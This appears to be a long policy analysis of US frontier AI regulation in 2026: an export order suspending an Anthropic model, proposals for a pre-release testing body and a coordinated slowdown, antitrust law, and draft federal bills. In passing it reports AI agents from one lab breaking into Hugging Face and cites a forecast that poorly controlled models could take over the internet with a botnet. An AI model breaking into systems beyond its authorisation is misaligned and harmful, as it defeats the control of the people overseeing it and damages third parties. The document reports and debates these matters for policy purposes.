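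Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. The letter threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all users' access to both models but kept selling its older ones.

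Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* (The Decoder) cites a report that officials had not objected to the planned release. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites another report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Both could be true if officials became worried only after the Amazon report.

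### The legal basis

Export controls restrict what American companies send abroad. The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country.

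The order is weakest on whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service outside these rules.

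Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. But according to the essay, the rules don't count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code. The order's legal basis was stronger for Anthropic's foreign staff, if they worked directly with the weights.

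A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

### How the controls ended

Commerce first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as well as for Anthropic's foreign staff. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It has also increased the number of harmless programming requests that get blocked.

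Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. It is not clear which of these the government had insisted on. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had to do to win the first relaxation.

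OpenAI never received a public order, but the government held back its next model too. Sam Altman told his staff in late June that the government had asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 and would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick then warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, The Decoder reports. The executive order had described such reviews as voluntary. About 20 partners got the model on June 26 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

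### Who bore the cost, and who gained

Anthropic lost the use of its best product for 19 days, and its customers lost a model they had just begun to try. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the reports by Bove and by Wingrove and Metz give the lost revenue or the number of customers who switched to a rival. According to Fortune (2026), the Defense Department said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, but the move followed an earlier dispute over military use.

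Anthropic's later accounts don't show the loss either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus for its public share offering, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter. Growth was slower than before, which thezvi blames on unpopular models, stronger competition and Fable's rules on keeping customer data. Almost all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, so the third-quarter figure could show only its after-effects. The Weiss Ratings investor newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* adds that few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

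The third-quarter figures imply that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If we assume, purely for illustration, that Fable 5 would have raised sales by 5 percent, its absence cost Anthropic roughly $120 million in lost sales. Anthropic had about a thousand times that amount, roughly $131 billion, in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

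The risk to Anthropic's share sale may have mattered more. During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch put its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days after listing at about $627 billion. It raised that estimate towards $720 billion once the ban ended. These are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses. Anthropic's prospectus lists the June order as something that could happen again and damage the company's reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

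OpenAI was the obvious company to gain, but it had little time to do so. For two weeks it competed against Anthropic's older models instead of Fable 5, and then the government restricted OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6. From July 1 to July 9, Fable 5 was on general sale while GPT-5.6 was still limited to approved partners. Developers outside the government's reach, such as the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, faced neither restriction. They may have gained customers, but there is no count of how many.

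The approved customers had a clearer advantage, because they could look for weaknesses in their systems with tools that their competitors couldn't buy. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his objection to "the government picking the customers". A small security company left off the list had reason to complain of favouritism, although it was never going to train a frontier model.

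### Access stopped, but did training?

The order halted access to finished models. Nothing in Anthropic's statements suggests that the company stopped training new ones, and the letter did not mention future models. Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by the time thezvi reviewed its prospectus in the autumn, so any interruption was short.

The order may still have delayed development. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best models for up to two weeks, and many AI researchers use such models in their work. Senior technical staff also spent days in Washington, and others had to build the new classifier. No one has published an estimate of the research time lost. The order imposed a licensing requirement after sales had begun, and it slowed products far more visibly than development.

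### An intervention that falls on the leader

A government that intervenes against the most capable model will, by design, intervene against whichever company is ahead. The June order did not force any newcomer to hire a lawyer or pay for an audit. In the grid, it comes closest to the speed limit, but it restricted only Anthropic, for 19 days, and the government had not published the limit.

Capability may not have been the real reason for the order. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked Commerce whether the capability was unique to Fable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations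 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon.

The government also restrained the next highly capable model, which came from OpenAI, so a purely political explanation is less likely. But OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got a threat of prosecution, so politics may have affected how the government acted even if it didn't affect the decision to act.

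### Predictability as a motive

Intervention of this kind gives a leading lab a reason besides keeping rivals out to want fixed rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government suspends one release in four without warning, for 60 days each time, which averages 15 days per release. A mandatory 15-day review before every release would take the same number of days on average. But the company could plan its launch around the review, and customers wouldn't build products on a model that was then suspended, so the company would prefer the review even if it had no competitors.

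Anthropic's statements fit this motive. On the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of government by negotiation "presidential regulation" and consider it less stable than a statute.

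A desire for predictability can't be Anthropic's only motive, because the company had supported state safety laws well before June. That desire may explain more about OpenAI, which opposed prior approval in 2025 and called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. But between those two dates, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the company another reason to change its position.

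A company that wants predictable rules may also want weak ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden several kinds of state AI law and set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever block one. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. A company that has just had a model blocked has reason to want a high bar, whether or not it hurts any rival. If lawmakers adopted such a bar against the public interest, that would be corrosive capture.

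### Could a smaller company have survived it?

Critics can cite the same events as evidence that regulation protects the leading labs. Anthropic could send a co-founder, Tom Brown, to meet Lutnick, offer the government staff and computing power, and support itself with its older products and its cash in the meantime. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* predicts that whatever rules follow will favour the firms now doing well. It notes that Mark Zuckerberg said much the same about social media rules in 2018.

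Large companies are already writing part of the next standard. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has invited other developers to join. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would have scored very low on this criterion. The criterion is sensible, but it would also have supported Anthropic's case in June.

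A 19-day ban would not by itself have ruined a start-up, which would spend about 5 percent of a year's cash in that time. But nobody knew on June 12 how long the ban would last. A start-up whose only product was under an open-ended ban would have struggled to raise money at all, and might not have got a meeting with the Commerce Secretary. Published criteria and a deadline for the government's decision would help such a company more than they would help Anthropic, which got through the ban without them.

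## The 2026 proposals for a standards body and a slower frontier

Two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to test frontier models before release. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further and asked the leading labs to slow down together. Critics accused both men of trying to protect their companies. The accusation may be right about Hassabis's plan but not Amodei's, because testing before release mainly delays sales, while a limit on development would slow the labs themselves.

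### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses securities professionals and is funded by its members' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

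The AI version, which Hassabis set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would develop in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and a minimum score for each. Any model that reaches those scores counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs volunteer to share each such model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
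3. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
4. If the danger is serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

The third stage is a licence to sell, and David Sacks made much the same point in August. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the plan "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He attributed the idea to both Amodei and Hassabis, but their plans differed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a release from the first day.

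A queue would form if the body employed too few testers. Suppose ten labs each submit four models a year and every review takes one team 30 days. Three teams could finish about 36 of the 40 reviews, and after a year a new model would wait about five weeks for its review to start. A fourth team would prevent the queue, and the labs could easily afford one. But Hassabis gives no deadline for the compulsory stage, and start-ups are less able to survive an open-ended wait than any other part of a review.

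His exemption depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of who built it. It covers models below the benchmark scores, "say from startups or academia", but not a startup's frontier model. The state laws would spare Safe Superintelligence most duties until it had $500 million in revenue, but under Hassabis's plan, the company's first frontier model would go through the same review as Google's.

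Benchmarks catch a small model with dangerous abilities, which a computing threshold can miss. But it is hard to decide how fast to raise the scores that trigger the rule. Raising them in step with the best models will limit the rule to a handful of labs, while leaving them fixed will extend it to more and more companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned about licensing thresholds.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis does not promise them a majority. The industry would provide most of the money, and the labs would help write the first tests. A lab that has worked on the tests can prepare for them better than a newcomer. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, which would remove that advantage.

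#### Support from customers and the Treasury

Fortune (2026) lists the plan's early supporters, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the payments company Block and the online storage company Box. Microsoft might gain from a barrier to entry, but Block and Box buy AI from the frontier developers and would pay higher prices as a result. Support from Block and Box is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to keep out competitors, though it doesn't show that the plan is harmless.

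In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that his talks with the administration were going well and that he hoped the body would be working "before year-end". Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

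The effect on a new developer would depend a good deal on how such a body divided its costs. If it spent $500 million a year and had ten members, an equal split would cost each member $50 million, a tenth of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. If each member paid 0.5 percent of its revenue instead, the same company would pay $2.5 million.

### FINRA and the small brokers

FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it was formed in 2007 and about 3,300 at the end of 2023. The number of registered brokers fell much less, from about 670,000 to 630,000, so the average number of brokers per firm rose by more than 40 percent. Small firms disappeared and larger ones absorbed many of their brokers, as the critics of AI regulation would expect.

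FINRA's fees alone are too small to explain this. For years, a firm with revenue of up to $1 million paid a flat $1,200 as its main annual fee, which is 0.12 percent of revenue for a firm with $1 million and 0.6 percent for one with $200,000. A small broker also pays registration fees and, more importantly, the salary of someone who keeps up with the rules.

The industry had other problems too. The number of firms was already falling before FINRA was created, and the financial crisis began soon afterwards. Online trading cut the commissions that small brokers depended on. Many brokers became investment advisers, whom FINRA does not oversee, and some probably did so to escape its rules. FINRA covers nearly all American brokers who deal with the public, so there is no comparable group outside its rules to measure them against. As with the lack of new banks, the record is consistent with the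 critics' account but does not prove it.

The comparison also leaves out a protection for small brokers. They make up most of FINRA's membership, and FINRA's by-laws reserve board seats for them and require more public members than industry members on the board. A body for frontier AI might have five to ten members, nearly all very large. An entrant would have no similar companies to represent it unless the founders reserved a seat for entrants.

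### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In a June policy framework, Amodei had already asked for compulsory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the framework would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Amodei's September essay asked for slower progress, which a licence to sell would not provide.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for pacing the frontier. The first is that models had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second is that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly controlled models might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally badly controlled group could take over the entire internet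 with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast. That is a fair criticism of the dates and the scale, though the break-in itself is well documented.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

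Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. This would delay products but not slow the frontier. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to exclude China, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

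#### The wait before self-improvement

At the end of November, Amodei turned the essay into five principles for a law, which Common Dreams describes in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would assess risks before training or internal use. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

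The waiting period would close the main gap in a licence to sell, because a lab could no longer use an unreleased model freely in its own research. Its effect depends on how much the new model speeds up that research. If the wait lasts w days and the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, the next model arrives late by

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

A 90-day wait for a model that doubles the speed of research would delay a lab by 45 days. If the model speeds up research by only 10 percent, the delay is about eight days. The rule would therefore slow a lab most when its new model is most useful for building the next one. An entrant whose models do not yet help much with research would lose little time. Of the measures in the two plans, this one is closest to the speed limit in the grid.

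A slowdown would also be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares it with arms control, where satellites could count missiles. But a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference if they had real access. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have so far given evaluators less access than employees get, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators in California also could not check a lab in China.

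### Why slowing down together raises antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts are strictest when competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, and normally condemn those agreements without asking whether they did any good. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. In a similar case in 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

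A good motive may not protect the labs' agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The labs would have to argue that their agreement made models safer in some way other than by reducing competition, for example by setting a common standard for testing.

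None of this prevents a company from slowing down on its own, as Sacks rightly said, and both labs had already done so to some extent. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Holland & Knight, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But Townhall also quotes Sacks telling the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and the legal risk begins with that kind of agreement.

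The Supreme Court held in the 1965 Pennington case, the mining dispute that Salop and Scheffman used as an example, that competitors may lobby for a law together even if they want it to hurt their rivals. The labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow everyone down, but a private agreement to slow down could violate antitrust law. Even companies that sincerely want a slowdown therefore have a reason to go to the government.

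#### The relief on offer

Amodei's request was fairly mild. Townhall quotes him as writing that it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least enable these discussions". Others described it in stronger terms. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, and Sacks wrote of suspending the law.

Government mediation would not by itself make an agreement between the companies legal, and customers could still sue for three times their losses. A 1984 law on joint research, since extended to production, offers protection that Holland & Knight consider only partial. It requires courts to weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm, and limits damages if the companies have notified the government. The law was written to help competitors do research together, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to do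 less research.

Congress could also pass a specific exemption or set the pace itself. If a statute imposed the limit, the companies could comply without an agreement. Amodei prefers regulation, but he also wants voluntary standards because he worries that "passing laws can take time", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

An antitrust exemption can protect a real cartel. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged customers fixed minimum commissions until 1975. That year the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions because the SEC supervised them. That supervision had not made the fixed rates good for customers. The SEC eventually ended them, so an overseer can correct the problem, but it took decades. The example is especially relevant to Hassabis's plan because his body would combine industry money, federal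 oversight and the power to coordinate a slowdown.

### The cartel charge, and the ties to METR

Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and want the state to protect an agreement between them. Il Foglio makes the argument in economic terms, as a classic case of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic voluntarily accepts outside evaluators, which costs it money, and this cost becomes an advantage only if the government makes competitors accept them too.

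The strength of this argument depends on what evaluators cost. If Anthropic does pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, that is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The same amount would be 40 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million a year. A law that required evaluation on that scale from every frontier developer would be a serious barrier, but one that required only a small team costing $5 million a year would not. Amodei's essay doesn't specify how large a team the law should require.

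The critics also complain about METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei named it as an example of a suitable evaluator. Sacks replied that METR is not independent because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". His allies have made several more specific claims, some more reliable than others.

The claim about staff is the easiest to confirm. The American Conservative notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Both facts are public knowledge. The magazine also states that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. If so, METR is connected to Anthropic through Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy, not through any payment by Anthropic.

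Townhall wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, led Anthropic's first large funding round. amuseonx's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that takes Sacks's side, says that Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million round in May 2021 and that Moskovitz took part. Anthropic's announcement at the time also named Tallinn as the lead investor. Both men invested early and have given a great deal of money to groups concerned about AI risk.

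The newsletter lists grants from a fund associated with Tallinn, including $516,000 to Encode AI and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project, both of which campaign or publish on AI risk. It does not list METR as a recipient. It also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing what any of these groups said.

METR responded that it takes no money from AI companies, according to The American Conservative. This addresses the suspicion that a lab could buy a good result, but not the concerns about shared donors or family ties. The existence of those ties does not show that they have affected METR's work. METR has also investigated OpenAI, and an evaluator that favoured Anthropic would have had more reason to be hard on that competitor.

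Amodei has mostly answered by discussing Anthropic's motives in general. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in October he listed choices that he said had cost the company money, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He also admitted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. His critics' own list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will want to stay ahead for the sake of safety, and will often look the same as a company that simply wants to stay ahead.

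Anthropic later chose Accenture, which has no obvious connection to the donors. But Accenture earns $200 million a year from Anthropic, so it has a strong reason not to upset the lab. A regulator could avoid both donor ties and this financial dependence by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all the labs. Hassabis's standards body could work roughly this way if the labs did not control its board.

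### What separates a cartel from a safety agreement

| | Ordinary price-fixing cartel | Amodei's coordination among labs | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Its members | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Once compulsory, any developer that releases a Frontier-class model in the US |
| Who may join? | Whoever the members accept | All frontier companies, on terms still to be settled | Any developer whose model reaches the scores |
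| Do the leaders give up output? | Yes, in order to raise prices | Yes, by improving their models more slowly | Up to 30 days of sales per model, and more in a slowdown |
| Who checks? | The members | Outside evaluators, and perhaps the government | The body's own testers, under federal oversight |

The leading labs' willingness to give up output is only limited reassurance about their motives, because cartels restrict output too. Suppose two labs each have $20 billion a year in sales and must spend $10 billion to build their next model. If both build it, they split the customers as before and each has $10 billion left. Neither can stop alone, because the other would take its customers. If they agree to skip the model, each keeps the full $20 billion and their customers go without a better product. Two labs worried only about safety would sign the same agreement. Amodei writes that coordination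 would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

How the labs use the saving is better evidence of their motives. The safety explanation becomes more credible if they spend it on safety research and outside evaluators can confirm this. An agreement that lasts until models pass certain tests is also less suspicious than one with no defined end.

Outsiders can undercut an ordinary cartel. A law that binds every developer would prevent this and leave customers with nowhere else to go. But a safety agreement also needs to cover outsiders, since an unsafe model from a company that didn't sign is just as dangerous. This favours a limit set by legislators over one negotiated by the members, even where the two limits would be identical.

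Whether challengers could catch up would then depend on the design of the limit. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a measure of ability, a challenger scores 80, and the rule lets no developer improve by more than 10 points a year. If both improve by the maximum, the gap stays at 20 points. If the limit applies only at the frontier, a challenger that gains 20 points a year reaches the leader in two years, with both at 120. Amodei speaks of pacing the frontier, which suggests a limit that applies only there, but he also wants evaluators in every frontier company. Sacks complained that these evaluators would police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". The cartel charge would be much stronger against a uniform limit than against one that let challengers catch up.

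### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei considers this similar to his first step. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development.

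The agreement is not legally binding, so a company could break its promise by dismissing its auditor without violating any statute. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. The signatories may still feel obliged to keep it, because the June order showed what the administration could do to a lab it distrusted and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. Neither would be a dependable way to enforce an agreement on safety.

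The accord has little in common with a cartel. It doesn't restrict anybody's output, and Meta, which critics describe as the main target of AI regulation, signed it. Newcomers don't have to sign. Those that don't could lose some cautious customers to signatories, but the auditors and board committees that signing requires cost little compared with a frontier training run.

### Three drafts of a federal law

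In December 2026, the main starting points for a federal frontier law were the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic that had reached the press in September. Details of the Great American AI Act come from Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), and details of the FRONTIER Act come from amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. For Anthropic's draft, the table relies on the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* and on a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

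| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $500 million in annual revenue and a frontier model | For the heaviest duties, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | For "catastrophic risk", death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Main duties | Publishing how the developer handles catastrophic risk | Published framework and yearly audit; for the largest developers, continuous outside verification as well | A variation on the FRONTIER Act, with disclosure of tests and incident reports |
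| Power to stop a model | No approval before release | Emergency restrictions, with a right of review | The Commerce Department may ask a federal court to block it |
| State laws | Overrides those on model development for three years | Overrides some, with exceptions | Overrides some, but keeps laws on children, whistleblowers and liability |
| Status in December 2026 | Discussion draft of June 4 | Introduced in July as H.R. 9925; Trahan is rewriting it | Never introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

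The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duty, continuous verification, would fall only on the leading companies, those above both of the large thresholds. It would test whether a developer's framework is good enough to keep the risk acceptable. The yearly audit instead checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer can make the audit easier by promising less. thezvi says that Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for California's law beside its own safety policy, and a critic he quotes calls the California framework the weaker of the two.

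The newsletter amuseonx warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could keep new labs out. Under these thresholds, a shortage would affect the leading labs first, because a start-up could spend $4 billion a year on development and still not need a verifier until its revenue passed $5 billion. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check every year whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

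The newsletter reports, citing the Washington Examiner, that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act. This is weak evidence that OpenAI wants to burden small competitors, since the heaviest duties would fall on OpenAI and not on them. OpenAI could still be trying to avoid something stricter. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said that private audits are not enough. A lab might reasonably prefer a verifier it hires to a government official.

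Anthropic's draft has drawn more suspicion for being weak than for being strict. Cimino said that overriding state law made sense only in exchange for a stronger national standard, and promised to narrow that part of the draft. thezvi replied that the draft did not contain a very strong standard. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also said that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Sacks had accused the labs of wanting the opposite, an approval process that would replace product liability. But Amodei's position came after two months of criticism, so it is better evidence of where Anthropic ended up than of what it originally wanted.

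Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline of her own plan in October. It would rely on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance is usually voluntary. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes that part but notes that the outline does not address conflicting state laws. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Trahan would then have to introduce her new version in the next House, which her party will control.

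## Entry and speed at the frontier since the rules began

While Congress was still considering drafts, developers had been living with the EU's duties since August 2025 and with California's SB 53 since January 2026. That is long enough for a first check of the critics' claim. If these rules protect the leading labs without slowing them, three things should have happened since then:

1. Fewer companies reach the frontier.
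2. The companies behind the leaders fall further behind.
3. The leaders improve as fast as before.

Checking this requires a common measure of capability, and the most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points represent roughly four months of progress and 10 points represent eight to nine months. Scores are typically uncertain by about 3 points either way, and developers can inflate a model's score by training it for popular benchmarks.

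### How many companies are near the top

The table shows how many developers, including the leader, had a model within 5 or 10 points of the highest score on each date. The counts use scores Epoch AI had published by September 2026.

| Date | Highest score | Developers within 5 points | Developers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | 130.0 | 6 | 8 |
| December 31, 2024 | 142.7 | 1 | 4 |
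| August 1, 2025 (day before the EU duties) | 147.5 | 5 | 7 |
| December 31, 2025 (day before SB 53) | 155.1 | 2 | 6 |
| August 13, 2026 | 162.5 | 2 | 8 |

After the EU duties began, the number of companies in the 5-point column fell from five to two, while the number in the 10-point column rose from seven to eight. Neither change is much evidence for the rules' critics or defenders, because the counts moved more than this before either law applied. At the end of 2024 OpenAI was alone within 5 points because it had just released its model o1, and by the next summer four other companies had caught up. In August 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot missed the 5-point group by less than 0.2 points.

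Five of the eight companies within 10 points of the leader in August 2026 are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta) and three are Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek). Meta is the only one that wasn't in that range a year earlier. It was 14.5 points behind the leader in August 2025 and 7.3 points behind a year later. Critics consider Meta the company most exposed to AI regulation, and it refused to sign the EU's code. Its return came with Muse Spark, a model it sells without releasing the weights, so it is weak evidence of how the rules affect open-weight developers.

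No company founded after 2023 has come within 10 points of the leader. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by a former OpenAI executive, has come closest among the newest companies. In July 2026 it released a model that scored 150, about the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier. The state laws would exempt it from most duties if its revenue is below $500 million, which seems likely for such a young company. The critics would predict that new companies lag behind the leader, but the same thing would happen if the price of computing kept new companies out.

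#### Companies inside and outside the rules

The Chinese developers are largely outside these rules in practice. The EU's act applies to any model on the European market, but its heavier duties normally start at 10^25 training operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 for its V4 Pro model, just under that threshold, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. Both are far below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

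If compliance costs were keeping companies away from the frontier, the Chinese group should have grown and the American group should have shrunk. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the number of Chinese companies within 10 points stayed at three, while the number of American companies rose from four to five. With so few companies, though, a single release could reverse the comparison.

Mistral fits the critics' prediction better. The French company was 2.5 points behind the leader in August 2024, 12 points behind when the EU duties began, and 20 points behind a year later. But the gap grew by about 10 points before the duties began and about 8 afterwards, so Mistral was already falling behind at least as fast before they applied. The 20-point figure rests on Mistral Medium 3.5, the only Mistral model in Epoch's table from after August 2025.

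### How far behind the followers are

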